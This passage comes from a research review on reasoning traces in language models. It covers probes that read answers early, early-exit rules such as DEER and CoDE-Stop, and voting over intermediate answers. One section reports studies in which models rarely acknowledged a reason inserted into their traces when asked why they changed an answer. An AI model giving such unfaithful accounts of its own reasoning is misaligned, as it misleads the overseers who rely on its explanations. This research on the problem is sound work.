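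In an exploratory test, the researchers replaced the hidden state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. The model can therefore name a candidate while reasoning without adopting it as its answer. On such tasks, a probe that finds the right answer partway through a trace may have found only a candidate that the model was about to discuss.

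The result reversed on MMLU. Han and colleagues used attention probes like those of Boppana and colleagues on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on. They tested the probes at every point in the trace where the next option mentioned differed from the final one. The probe for the final answer was 63 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, and the probe for the next option was 23 points more accurate. Even before the trace had mentioned any option, the probe for the final answer was 40 points ahead. The next-word objection therefore does not account for the early readings on MMLU.

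Han and colleagues could not establish why the results differ. The task, model, probe and choice of tokens all changed between the experiments. They tried to run both models on both tasks with the same method, but the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably on DecisionDepth.

The MMLU experiment is more useful for studying abandoned answers because it kept only the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B answered wrongly. On these, the probe gave the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct option 11.5% of the time. The other two options averaged a little over 4% each, less than half the rate of the correct option.

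This resembles the comparison with wrong options proposed earlier for separating unused knowledge from chance, and the result slightly favors unused knowledge. However, the correct option may have been more plausible than the others. The probe was also trained on traces that mostly ended correctly, so its mistakes may have favored correct options. The main finding is that, for most of these wrong answers, the hidden states pointed to the wrong option through most of the trace.

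The next-word objection is weaker before a trace begins, because a long reasoning trace rarely opens with a candidate answer. It still applies in part to Cox and colleagues, whose models wrote short explanations. Some of these gave a verdict in the first sentence, so a probe at the colon could have detected a verdict that was only a few words away.

### Reasoning inserted by hand

If a reasoning trace only justified an answer fixed in advance, changing the trace should not change the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They used 50 requests for lists in which one item almost always appears, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Into each trace they inserted a sentence in the model's own voice that gave a reason to avoid that item. Some reasons were plausible, while others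 were extreme, such as a declared hatred of humans.

| Model | Item included, no insertion | Plausible reason inserted | Extreme reason inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

Without the inserted sentence, the item's inclusion was predictable with over 99% accuracy before the model wrote anything. Inserting that one sentence reversed the outcome in most cases. High predictability therefore shows what the model will do if its reasoning trace proceeds as usual, but the trace can still determine the answer.

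When Hao and colleagues asked the models why they had left the item out, the models often did not give the inserted reason. They acknowledged extreme reasons in 1% to 18% of cases, and plausible ones in 14% of cases for Qwen3-8B, 35% for DeepSeek-R1 and 71% for Qwen3-235B. Asking a model why it changed its answer is therefore a poor way to find out which part of the trace caused the change.

The inserted sentences were closer to instructions than to arguments, and the lists had no correct answer for the model to return to. Inserted text may have less lasting influence when a model can check the answer and has room to do so. For example, the false corrections that Zhou and colleagues inserted rarely changed the final answer when the model could continue.

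### Where the trace does the work

The clearest cases in which a model works out its answer in the written reasoning are puzzles that require a running calculation. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on 12 tasks with Qwen3-32B and with a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on those tasks. Two of the tasks were to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence and whether a path connects two points in a network. Without written reasoning, the models did little better than guess on these two tasks, and the probes predicted their final answers from the early hidden states no better.

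On the counting task, the probe stayed near 50% after each digit until the last, then rose above 90%. The model can settle little before the last digit because each new occurrence of the counted digit reverses the answer. If a researcher forced an answer halfway through, the current count would give the right one about half the time. Any "lost answer" found this way would be right only by chance, even if the model had counted correctly up to that point.

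On knowledge questions, Xu and colleagues found an early but coarse signal, which they attribute to pattern matching rather than a planned line of reasoning. This is consistent with the results on MMLU and on anachronisms. The answer seems largely settled in advance when a model can recall it or judge the case immediately, and more so in larger models. Decisions to call a tool often seem settled in advance too, although features of the request may explain part of the signal. When the answer takes several steps that each depend on the previous result, the model usually works out the answer in the trace.

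GPQA Diamond lies in between. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's traces, the probe and the forced answer both failed to predict the final option in about 40% of cases. Two independent random guesses would both fail in 56%, so there was some early signal, but many final answers were not yet readable. Studies have found many lost answers on GPQA questions, and a choice made before the trace cannot explain all of them unless they are concentrated in the traces with a readable final answer.

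Most of the evidence for early answers comes from questions with two options. These cannot show whether a model returns to its original mistake, because there is only one wrong answer it could end on. With four-option questions, a researcher could take the traces that reached the right option and then ended on a wrong one, and check how often the probe had predicted that same wrong option before the trace began. If the probe had predicted it much more often than either of the other wrong options, that would support the settled-answer account.

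## Whether stopping the trace early saves correct answers

A model that abandons a correct answer would have kept it if its trace had ended sooner. An exit rule has to work without the answer key that oracle stopping uses, so it will also stop some traces before the model has corrected a mistake.

Researchers design most exit rules to save tokens, and they count a rule as successful if it shortens traces while accuracy stays about the same. Raising accuracy is harder, because the rule must stop the model before it abandons a correct answer more often than before it corrects a wrong one. A rule can save many tokens while rarely doing either.

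### How the rules work

Most exit rules use the same loop. They pause the trace, force an answer and compute a score. If the score passes a threshold, the forced answer becomes the final one. Otherwise the model discards it and continues from where it paused.

The simplest score is agreement between successive forced answers. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes Dynasor-CoT, a method from the developers of the Certaindex certainty measure, which forces an answer every 32, 64 or 128 tokens and stops once several in a row match. Liu and Wang's answer-convergence rule also waits for the answer to stop changing. The main setting is K, the number of matching answers required. Frequent checks add many tokens. If a forced answer takes 16 tokens, checking every 32 tokens adds 50% to the trace's token count, and checking every 128 adds 12.5%.

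DEER, the method introduced in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025), uses the model's confidence instead. It checks only where the model moves from one line of thought to another, at words such as "Wait". If the l tokens of the trial answer have probabilities p₁ to p_l, the confidence is their geometric mean:

c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_l)^(1/l).

For the answer 41, written as two tokens with probabilities 0.90 and 0.98, c is 0.94. With a threshold of 0.95, the trace would continue.

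A third type of rule uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In Tan and colleagues' version, each answer token contributes −p log₂ p, where p is the token's probability, and the trace is stopped when the average contribution is at most α/(e ln 2). The largest value −p log₂ p can take is 1/(e ln 2), about 0.53, so α sets the threshold as a share of that maximum. With α at 0.2, a one-token answer needs a probability of about 0.92. For such short answers, the entropy rule is nearly the same as the confidence rule on a different scale.

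These scores use a single reading or a run of identical answers. CoDE-Stop, from *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026), also uses changes in confidence over time. It stops at check k if either of two conditions holds.

The first condition is that the confidence c_k reaches a threshold that rises over the first few checks:

r_k = min(r_max, r_min + k × (r_max − r_min)/steps).

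With the published settings of 0.90, 0.95 and two steps, the threshold is 0.925 at the first check and 0.95 from the second onwards.

The second condition detects traces that are getting nowhere. The method flags check i as unstable when

2c_i − c_(i−1) < 0.55.

The left side predicts the next reading by extending a straight line through the last two. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 gives 0.5 and counts as unstable, while a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 gives 0.6 and does not. Each unstable check has a weight of ln(T_k/T_i) + 1, where T_i is its position in tokens and T_k is the current position. An unstable check at token 1,000 has a weight of 1 at first and about 3.1 by token 8,000. The trace stops when the total weight reaches a limit, τ.

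This second condition stops traces that look unlikely to succeed, so it mainly saves tokens. The saving could be large, since Qwen3-4B's correct traces on the AIME averaged about 12,000 tokens and its incorrect ones more than 25,000.

### One question under two rules

The invented question about multiples of 3 and 5 can show how two rules stop the same trace at different points. In the new trace below, the model gives 47 as its answer for a while before taking into account that only multiples of exactly one of the two numbers count. The full trace has 1,500 tokens and ends with the right answer, 41.

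| Check | Tokens so far | What the trace has reached | Forced answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Counts 33 multiples of 3 and 20 of 5 | 53 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 400 | Subtracts the six shared multiples once | 47 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 600 | Repeats the subtraction | 47 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 800 | Confirms that there are six shared multiples | 47 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1,000 | Rereads the words "exactly one" | 41 | 0.78 |
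| 6 | 1,200 | Adds 27 and 14 | 41 | 0.97 |

An agreement rule with K = 3 stops at check 4, because the model has given 47 three times in a row. It cuts 700 tokens but returns a wrong answer. A confidence rule with a threshold of 0.95 stops at check 6 with 41 and cuts 300 tokens. If each forced answer takes 16 tokens, the net savings are 636 and 204 tokens, respectively.

The model never abandons a correct answer in this trace, so stopping early cannot save one. In the first section's trace, the model gave forced answers of 53, 41, 47, 47 and 47, abandoning the correct answer, 41. Suppose its confidence in them was 0.50, 0.82, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.99. The confidence rule would stop at the fourth checkpoint and the agreement rule at the fifth, both with the wrong answer, 47. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.8 would stop that trace at the second checkpoint and keep 41. But it would also stop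 the new trace at the second checkpoint, with 47, before the model corrected its answer. Accuracy across the two traces would therefore be the same as without early stopping.

### Tokens saved and accuracy given up

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues compared seven ways of ending a trace, including letting the model stop on its own, on four open-weight models with a limit of 32,768 tokens. They applied every rule to the same set of traces, so differences in accuracy do not come from sampling new traces. They also forced an answer from any full trace that reached the limit. Otherwise, an exit rule would get credit for answering questions on which the full trace had run out of tokens.

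The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over AIME 2024 and 2025, MATH-500, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Total tokens include the forced answers. EAT and RCPD are two other rules based on confidence or uncertainty.

| Rule | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 78.4% | 8,344 | 8,344 |
| RCPD | 77.8% | 8,221 | 8,565 |
| DEER | 77.4% | 6,176 | 6,294 |
| CoDE-Stop | 76.9% | 5,865 | 5,960 |
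| EAT | 73.6% | 6,547 | 6,777 |
| Think or Not (entropy) | 69.8% | 6,595 | 11,668 |
| Answer convergence | 51.1% | 2,051 | 3,191 |

No stopping rule had a higher average accuracy than the full trace on any of the four models. RCPD matched the full trace on one, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but hardly shortened the traces. Accuracy improved in three of the 92 combinations of rule, model and benchmark, by at most 0.2 percentage points. Halving the token limit did not improve overall accuracy either.

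DEER and CoDE-Stop offer the best tradeoff between tokens and accuracy among the rules that save a useful number of tokens. On Qwen3-4B, DEER cut total tokens by 25% and lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, while CoDE-Stop cut them by 29% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Accuracy fell further on the larger Qwen3-14B, by 3.7 points with DEER and 5.2 with CoDE-Stop, for token savings of 38% and 43%. Much of the loss on Qwen3-14B came from GPQA Diamond, where DEER lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 56.0%. Both figures come from the same traces, so at least 9.2% of the traces would have ended in a right answer but were stopped on a wrong one.

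Some reported savings depend on how tokens are counted. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues say that CoDE-Stop cuts total token use by 25% to 50%. That range matches the percentage cuts in reasoning length, averaged across benchmarks, but their figures for average total tokens give savings of 19% to 43%. The count should include the forced answers because they can use more tokens than the shorter reasoning saves. The entropy rule, for example, shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning by 21% but increased total tokens by 40%.

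DEER adds little compute because it checks rarely. Qwen3-4B's AIME traces averaged about 16,300 tokens but contained only about 14 steps at which DEER checks. DEER would therefore miss most of the short-lived correct answers that Caldarella and colleagues find by forcing an answer after every line.

DEER's accuracy also varies greatly between studies. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, tested it again as a baseline for a training method. It lowered Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 69.4% to 49.8%, while the loss in the earlier comparison was 1.0 point. Part of the difference comes from two programming benchmarks that the earlier comparison did not include. On one of them, HumanEval, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 50.8%. But accuracy also fell by 10 points on GSM8K, where the earlier comparison showed no loss.

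A difference in how the researchers implemented the rule could explain the conflict. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models are overconfident in their trial answers and that the original DEER also requires these models, after giving a trial answer, to produce the marker that closes the trace. On MATH-500, a version of DEER that used only the marker was more accurate than one that used only confidence. A test without the marker requirement would stop many Qwen3 traces too soon.

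The right threshold also differs between models. In the retest, DEER almost never stopped gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, so it saved no tokens there, but it cut Qwen3-4B's tokens on GSM8K by three-quarters.

The confidence formula may work poorly for programming. When a trial answer is a whole program, most of its tokens are predictable, so the geometric mean of their probabilities can stay high even if one token is doubtful. A program with 99 tokens at a probability of 0.999 and one at 0.3 has a confidence of 0.987, although whether the program runs correctly could depend on that one token.

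### Stopping at the first stated answer

Kang and colleagues avoid forced answers by detecting answers that the reasoning model writes on its own. They trained a small model (1.7 billion parameters) to take the question and one sentence of the trace at a time and classify whether the sentence states an answer. The rule ends the trace at the first sentence that does, whether or not the answer is right.

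Kang and colleagues' second version lets the trace run longer on some questions. Another small model takes only the question as input and predicts whether the trace is likely to correct a wrong answer. If it predicts a correction, the rule doesn't stop the trace until the third stated answer. To train this model, they labeled each question by whether a trace for it had contained a correction.

They applied both versions to Qwen3-8B. The percentages in parentheses are tokens saved.

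| Benchmark | Full trace | First stated answer | Question-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% (28.7%) | 79.6% (21.6%) |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% (23.2%) | 65.8% (21.7%) |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% (36.5%) | 89.4% (34.1%) |
| MATH-500 | 97.4% | 94.4% (49.4%) | 96.0% (37.6%) |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2% | 76.9% (28.4%) | 78.4% (19.1%) |
| Average | 84.7% | 80.9% (29.9%) | 81.8% (24.5%) |

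Stopping at the first stated answer lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, about as much as the later text adds when the model can finish, so the rule mostly prevented corrections. The question-aware version recovered 0.9 points but saved less. It helped most on MATH-500, where it recovered more than half of the loss, and did slightly worse than the simpler rule on AMC.

Every setting that Kang and colleagues describe saved tokens but lowered accuracy, and changing the two thresholds changed how much. The mildest setting they report saved 12.0% of tokens and lowered accuracy by about 1 point, while the most aggressive saved 40.7% and lowered it by 8.1 points.

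Zhang and colleagues' probe, which estimates whether the answer is right, saved tokens on a different model without lowering accuracy. An estimate of correctness is therefore more useful than knowing only that an answer exists, though neither rule raised accuracy.

### Stable wrong answers

An answer stops changing when nothing in the trace leads the model to revise it. This can happen after a sound derivation or an undetected mistake. In the example above, the model repeated 47 because none of its checks corrected the misreading.

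Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that a series of entropies does not determine which answers the model favored. If 90% of rollouts end in 41 and 10% in 47, the entropy is the same as when the shares are reversed. A rule that stops the trace when entropy is low will therefore stop once the model has nearly settled on an answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

On MATH-500, the answer-convergence rule stopped Qwen3-4B after an average of 897 tokens, compared with 5,210 for the full trace, and accuracy fell from 94.0% to 61.5%. In at least 32.5% of traces, then, the early answers agreed on a wrong answer when the full trace would have ended with the right one. A larger K would avoid some of these errors but save fewer tokens.

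A model with a strong first guess can give the same answer repeatedly before reasoning and still be wrong. Tan and colleagues adapted several exit rules to decide, at the start of each question, whether the model should reason in full or answer directly. With a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the agreement rule skipped reasoning on 53.0% of GPQA Diamond questions, and accuracy fell from 47.5% to 31.3%. When the researchers treated agreement as the probability that the direct answer was right, it differed from the actual accuracy by 64 percentage points on average.

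Confidence is a better guide, but it has a similar limitation. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues forced an answer before each "Wait" in 480 AIME 2024 traces from Nemotron-Nano-8B. More confident answers were more often right, but confidence was even more closely related to whether the current answer matched the model's final one. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues found that confidence also tends to rise in traces that end wrong, and that it separates right from wrong traces better near the start than later.

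This helps explain why confidence rules save tokens without raising accuracy. They stop where the answer is unlikely to change, and a model can lose a right answer only by changing it. The same readings in the Nemotron traces test this more directly. For each one, the researchers calculated

U = (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) − (1 if the current answer is right, otherwise 0).

U is 1 when further reasoning corrects a wrong answer, −1 when it loses a correct one, and 0 when correctness does not change. Its average was highest at low confidence and shrank as confidence rose, so further reasoning had little average benefit at the highest confidence. An average near zero means that corrections and losses are both rare or roughly cancel out. To raise accuracy, a stopping rule would need to stop where the average is clearly negative.

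Stopping a trace when Nemotron's confidence first reaches 0.95 could still save many tokens. The model generated a median of 1,766 more tokens after that point, and many traces continued for over 10,000 more.

### More losses in shorter traces

If a model loses correct answers by reasoning for too long, it should lose fewer when its traces are shorter. Caldarella and colleagues tested this on models that reason about images by stopping each trace once its forced answer had stayed the same for K consecutive steps.

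| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average steps | Lost answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Unchanged for 5 steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Unchanged for 2 steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

Both rules cut the traces by about half or more, lowered accuracy and increased the number of losses counted. A shortened trace can have a loss that the full trace does not, because the rule changes which answer counts as final. Suppose the right answer is 41 and successive forced answers are 41, 47, 47, 47 and 41. The full trace has no loss because it ends on 41, but a rule that stops during the run of 47s makes 47 the final answer and creates a loss. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call the full pattern a "detour success" when the right answer leads at the start and end of a trace but not throughout. Caldarella and colleagues suggest that stopping early may cut off useful recoveries.

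But this mechanism cannot explain the size of the increase. Accuracy and the loss rate add up to the share of traces that were right at some point, which is 76.6% for the full traces. Cutting a trace short can only remove readings, so this share should stay the same or fall. With K = 5, it is 82.7% (64.3% accuracy plus an 18.4% loss rate).

If both rows used the same traces and readings, the loss rate could rise by no more than the 2.2 points that accuracy fell, but it rose by 8.3 points. The rows may come from different runs or question sets, or the researchers may have calculated the loss rates differently. Counting right answers that appear only after the exit would not explain the discrepancy, because the loss rate would still be at most 12.3%. The test therefore gives some evidence that waiting for a stable answer does not protect right answers, but its loss rates do not reliably measure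 how much harm the rule does.

### Reported gains in accuracy

A few results show higher accuracy with an exit rule. Some of the largest gains are in Tan and colleagues' experiment, where each rule decided before the trace began whether the model should reason. Three of the rules raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 33.3% to 40.0%. All the AIME accuracies in that comparison are multiples of one-fifteenth, so the gain is one problem out of 15 or two out of 30. DEER raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 62.1% to 65.7%, a gain of about seven questions out of 198.

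Tan and colleagues picked the thresholds for DEER, the entropy rule and the probe by hand to show each at its best. With several thresholds, rules, models and benchmarks to choose from, some gains of this size could arise by chance. Even the best rule on the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe, sometimes did worse than choosing at random which questions to reason about.

The gains are also weak evidence about abandoned answers, because the rules did not stop a trace partway through. The researchers sampled one response with reasoning and one without, and the rule selected between them. Even when told to skip its reasoning, the largest model wrote 6,576 tokens on average on GPQA Diamond, compared with 6,690 in normal use. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes starts reasoning again after being told that it has finished. DEER was then choosing between two long attempts, which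 can help even if neither attempt abandoned a correct answer.

A more direct attempt used Gemma 4 12B, which had lost the right answer on 14.9% of questions in the experiment described earlier. The researcher trained linear probes to recognise the points where stopping should help. One probe predicted whether the current answer was right. The others predicted whether the answer would change, whether it would change to a wrong one, and whether a right answer would end up wrong. The training data came from 150 questions with ten runs each, read at every tenth of the trace from 10% to 90%. Only 1,085 of the resulting 13,500 examples had a right answer that ended up wrong.

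The probe for any change of answer was the most accurate at its own task but the least useful for stopping, because it flags corrections as well as losses, and stopping before a correction keeps a wrong answer. The probe for losses worked best for stopping, with the probe for current correctness slightly behind. One would expect this order because only the loss probe is meant to predict both whether the answer is correct now and whether it will be correct later.

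Even so, stopping raised accuracy by at most 5.2% on the questions that had shown a loss, and by at most 8.3% on a smaller subset of them. These are the best results from probes at 13 layers, so they probably overstate what a probe chosen in advance would achieve. If the 5.2% is a gain in percentage points, it would add about 0.8 points to accuracy over all 1,198 questions, provided the probe did no harm on the rest. A test restricted to questions with losses cannot rule out such harm, because most of the correct answers that a false alarm could spoil are on the other questions.

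## Choosing the answer from intermediate points of the trace

An exit rule can use only the part of the trace written so far. The alternative is to let the trace finish, collect answers from several points along it and choose among them. This method can compare an early answer of 41 directly with a late answer of 47, and it can still choose the final answer if nothing earlier looks better. It saves no tokens and usually requires many more, so its only purpose is to raise accuracy.

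### Voting over sub-thoughts

*Beyond the Last Answer* describes a simple version, which chooses by majority:

1. The model writes a full trace, taking the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding).
2. A program splits the trace into "subthoughts" at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm".
3. The model restarts once after each sub-thought, with all the text up to that point, and continues to an answer.
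4. The most frequent answer wins. In a tie, the one that appeared earliest wins.

The tests covered seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024 and 2025, once with greedy continuations and once with sampled ones. In most of these 28 comparisons, the vote was at least as accurate as the original final answer. The largest gains were 13.3 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 10.0 on AIME 2025. Accuracy fell by 6.7 points for DeepScaleR-1.5B in one setting and by 3.3 for QwQ-32B in another.

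Each exam has 30 problems, so the largest gain among the 28 results is a net four problems. The researchers write that they never saw the vote discard a correct final answer, but the two drops in accuracy mean it must have done so at least three times.

Part of the gain may come from giving the model more tokens to finish. Each call could produce at most 8,192 new tokens, so the original trace had to reach its answer within that limit, while a restart after token 6,000 could run to about token 14,200. AIME traces are often longer than 8,192 tokens, and *Settle* found that a higher limit alone removed most of the apparent losses on easier problems. Running the original traces with a higher limit would separate this effect from the effect of voting.

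Greedy continuations raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by 10 points on AIME 2025, which is hard to explain without some such effect. A model that resumes its own greedy trace, again taking the most probable token each time, should write the same remaining text and reach the same answer. Every vote would then match the original answer, and accuracy could not change. The gain could come from the token limit, a difference in how the restart formats the partial trace, or small numerical differences between runs, which can change the token that greedy decoding picks.

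### What the order of the answers can decide

In the earlier invented question about multiples of 3 and 5, the right answer is 41. Suppose the model writes two traces for this question, and a researcher restarts each from eight points.

| | Answers from the eight restarts, in order | Original final answer | Majority | Majority with later votes weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 41, 41, 41, 53, 41, 47, 47, 47 | 47 | 41 | 47 |
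| Trace B | 47, 47, 47, 53, 47, 41, 41, 41 | 41 | 47 | 41 |

In trace A, majority voting recovers the abandoned answer by four votes to three. In trace B, the model corrected itself late, and majority voting rejects the correction by the same margin. The last column weights the votes in order, from 1 for the first to 8 for the eighth. With these weights, 47 beats 41 by 21 to 11 in trace A, and 41 beats 47 by 21 to 11 in trace B.

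The two sequences are identical except that 41 and 47 are swapped. A rule that uses only the counts and order of the answers, and always picks one of these two numbers, must therefore get one trace right and the other wrong. Whether such a rule helps overall depends on which pattern is more common.

With forced answers, there is good reason to favor later votes. Gains outnumber losses in most of the studies that allow a comparison, so later answers are more accurate on average. This reason doesn't apply to full continuations, because the chance of eventually ending with the right answer does not, on average, rise or fall along a trace. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* reports results consistent with this for a cut at three-quarters of the trace. Across 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks, the rewritten endings were less accurate than the originals in 13 and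 more accurate in seven. Any average gain from sub-thought voting therefore has to come from pooling answers rather than from returning to a point where the model was doing better.

*ReHoPER* (2026) offers some support for keeping early answers in the final vote. Its method has a model answer a series of intermediate questions and produce a candidate answer after each. Voting over all the candidates so far was the best final rule or tied for best in 48 of 63 configurations. But the votes also came from several separate paths, so the result does not isolate the value of early answers within one trace.

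### The same tokens spent on independent traces

Instead of a dozen restarts, one could use the compute to run the model several times from the question alone and take the most frequent answer. This method, called majority voting or self-consistency, is the natural baseline, but *Beyond the Last Answer* compares its vote only with a single trace.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* reports the missing comparison for gpt-oss-20b, with each method generating the same number of tokens. The benchmarks are FrontierScience-Olympiad (hard science problems), the February 2026 HMMT mathematics contest, and AIME 2025. In the last column, the model rewrites the ending of each independent trace once, and an answer counts for more if both the original and the rewritten ending reach it.

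| Benchmark | Tokens | Independent traces | Sub-thought voting | Weighted by rewritten endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | 250,000 | 48.2% | 46.4% | 50.2% |
| | 1 million | 52.3% | 51.8% | 53.2% |
| | 5 million | 53.7% | 53.6% | 53.7% |
| HMMT | 250,000 | 73.6% | 73.2% | 75.2% |
| | 1 million | 77.5% | 77.8% | 80.0% |
| | 5 million | 80.7% | 79.0% | 81.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 250,000 | 88.1% | 86.0% | 88.8% |
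| | 1 million | 89.6% | 88.6% | 90.1% |
| | 5 million | 90.0% | 89.7% | 90.1% |

Sub-thought voting scored lower than independent voting in eight of the nine comparisons, by up to 2.1 points, and higher in one, by 0.3. These budgets cover several initial traces, each with its own restarts, so the test does not measure voting within a single trace. Pooling several traces should make the sub-thought votes more varied, which, if anything, helps the method.

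Another result from the same experiment seems to favor sub-thought voting, but it conflicts with a second reported figure, and the two can't both be right. Sub-thought voting is reported to have reached 80.7% on HMMT with about 3.2 million tokens, 61% of what independent voting used, but its accuracy at 5 million tokens is listed as 79.0%.

Independent traces may not outperform every sequential method. Sharma and Chopra (2025) report in *The Sequential Edge* that a sequential method with entropy-weighted votes can beat independent voting at equal compute.

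### Why votes from one trace are worth less

Continuations from one trace share text. If the model misread the question in its second paragraph, every continuation after that point starts from text that contains the misreading, and eight votes for the resulting answer may be little stronger evidence than one.

A standard formula from survey sampling gives a rough measure of this. For a given question, let ρ be the correlation between whether one continuation is right and whether another from the same trace is right. Then n votes carry about as much information as

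n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 14 votes and ρ = 0.3, the result is about 2.9. However many restarts one adds, it never exceeds 1/ρ.

A restart also takes fewer tokens than a fresh trace, because it only writes the rest of the trace. If the n cuts are evenly spaced and each continuation is as long as the text it replaces, the original trace and all its restarts use as many tokens as (n + 1)/2 full traces, or 7.5 traces for 14 sub-thoughts. Sub-thought voting then provides more information per token than voting over fresh traces only if ρ is below 1/(n + 1), which is 0.067 in this case, so even a weak correlation cancels the saving.

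The correlation depends strongly on where the trace is cut. When *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* cut wrong gpt-oss-20b traces on AIME 2025 after a quarter of their length, the rewritten ending gave the same wrong answer 17% of the time. This rose to 29% for cuts at half the length and 43% for cuts at three-quarters. The problems were the same, so the increase comes from the extra text that the original and rewritten endings share. Late restarts therefore need the least new text but give the least informative votes, especially when the trace has already gone wrong.

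The experiment also shows this with an oracle that picks the right answer whenever the pool contains it. Cutting a trace at three-quarters and rewriting the ending produces a second answer while generating only about a quarter of a trace more, so the same amount of generated text yields about 1.6 times as many answers. If these answers were independent, the larger pool should contain the right one more often than a pool of fresh traces with the same total length. In most of the 20 combinations, it did not.

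### Weighting the votes

Majority voting fails when the model usually gets the question wrong. Suppose the right answer is 41, and each trace has a 60% chance of giving 41 and a 40% chance of giving 47. The majority of seven independent traces is then right 71% of the time. If the chances are reversed, the majority is right only 29% of the time, compared with 40% for a single trace. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurts small models on most hard science problems. A rule can recover a right answer that is in the minority only if it gives some votes more weight than others.

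The weighted method in the table does this by checking whether an answer survives a rewrite of the trace's last quarter. An answer that appears in both endings gets a weight of 1, and one that appears in only one gets 1/4. (Other versions use 1/2 or 1/8.) Let r_C be the chance that a right answer reappears and r_W the chance that a wrong one does. With only two possible answers and enough traces, the weighted vote picks the right one whenever its share of the traces exceeds

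r_W / (r_C + r_W).

For gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, right answers reappeared at an average rate of 87.8% and wrong ones at 42.6%, which lowers the threshold from the usual 50% to 33%. The threshold for a particular problem may be quite different. Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations, by 7 to 60 percentage points.

Part of that gap could reflect popularity, because the right answer is often the most common one, and a common answer is more likely than a rare one to recur even in a fresh run. But popularity alone would not change which answer wins once there are enough traces, because the weights would favor the answer already ahead. On AIME 2025, Ministral 3 14B reached 61.6% with the weighted vote, while ordinary voting levelled off at 57.6%. The shared prefix must therefore contain information about correctness that the vote counts lack.

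Other methods base their weights on the model's confidence. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) weights each trace's vote by a confidence score and can discard the least confident traces before voting. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) uses the change in confidence from the start to the end of a trace, which tends to be positive in correct traces and smaller or negative in wrong ones. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains a classifier on the whole series of confidence values and adds up the classifier's scores for each answer.

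Confidence is less reliable than these designs suggest. The comparison with rewritten endings also tested how well several confidence scores separate right from wrong answers to the same question. On the harder benchmarks, their AUROCs were often near 0.5, which is chance level. For Ministral 3 14B, a score called self-certainty had AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.41, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Filtering by confidence can also lower accuracy. On FrontierScience at 1 million tokens, keeping only the 10% of gpt-oss-20b's traces that were most confident near the end reduced accuracy from 52.3% to 42.5%.

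How much it helps to weight votes by confidence also varies between equally accurate models. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), two training methods produced nearly identical single-attempt accuracy, but confidence-weighted voting improved one model much more than the other.

All of these weights compare separate traces, but scores from confidence, a probe or a verifier (a second model that grades candidate answers) can also compare answers within one trace. In the first invented trace, choosing the answer with the highest probe score (0.71) recovers the correct but abandoned 41, while choosing the one with the highest hypothetical confidence (0.99) keeps the wrong final answer, 47.

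Ballon and colleagues found that confidence rises along the trace for wrong answers as well as right ones. Choosing the most confident answer would then usually mean choosing a late one, so this method may often miss a correct answer that the model reached earlier and abandoned.

Selecting an answer places fewer demands on a score than deciding when to stop, because the score only has to rank the answers within a trace and doesn't have to be calibrated. But it must distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, so the high AUROCs reported for correctness probes, which are pooled across questions, are weak evidence of how well those probes would select answers.

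### How much of the oracle's gain voting recovers

*Beyond the Last Answer* does not report how many problems had a right answer among their continuations, so its gains cannot be expressed as a share of what an oracle would achieve on the same traces. A rough comparison can be made with the study by Caldarella and colleagues, in which an oracle raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 33.3 points for both language models tested. The best sub-thought gain on that exam was 10.0 points, or 30% of the oracle's gain, and several models gained at least 6.7 points, or 20%. Voting can also lower accuracy, as it did for QwQ-32B.

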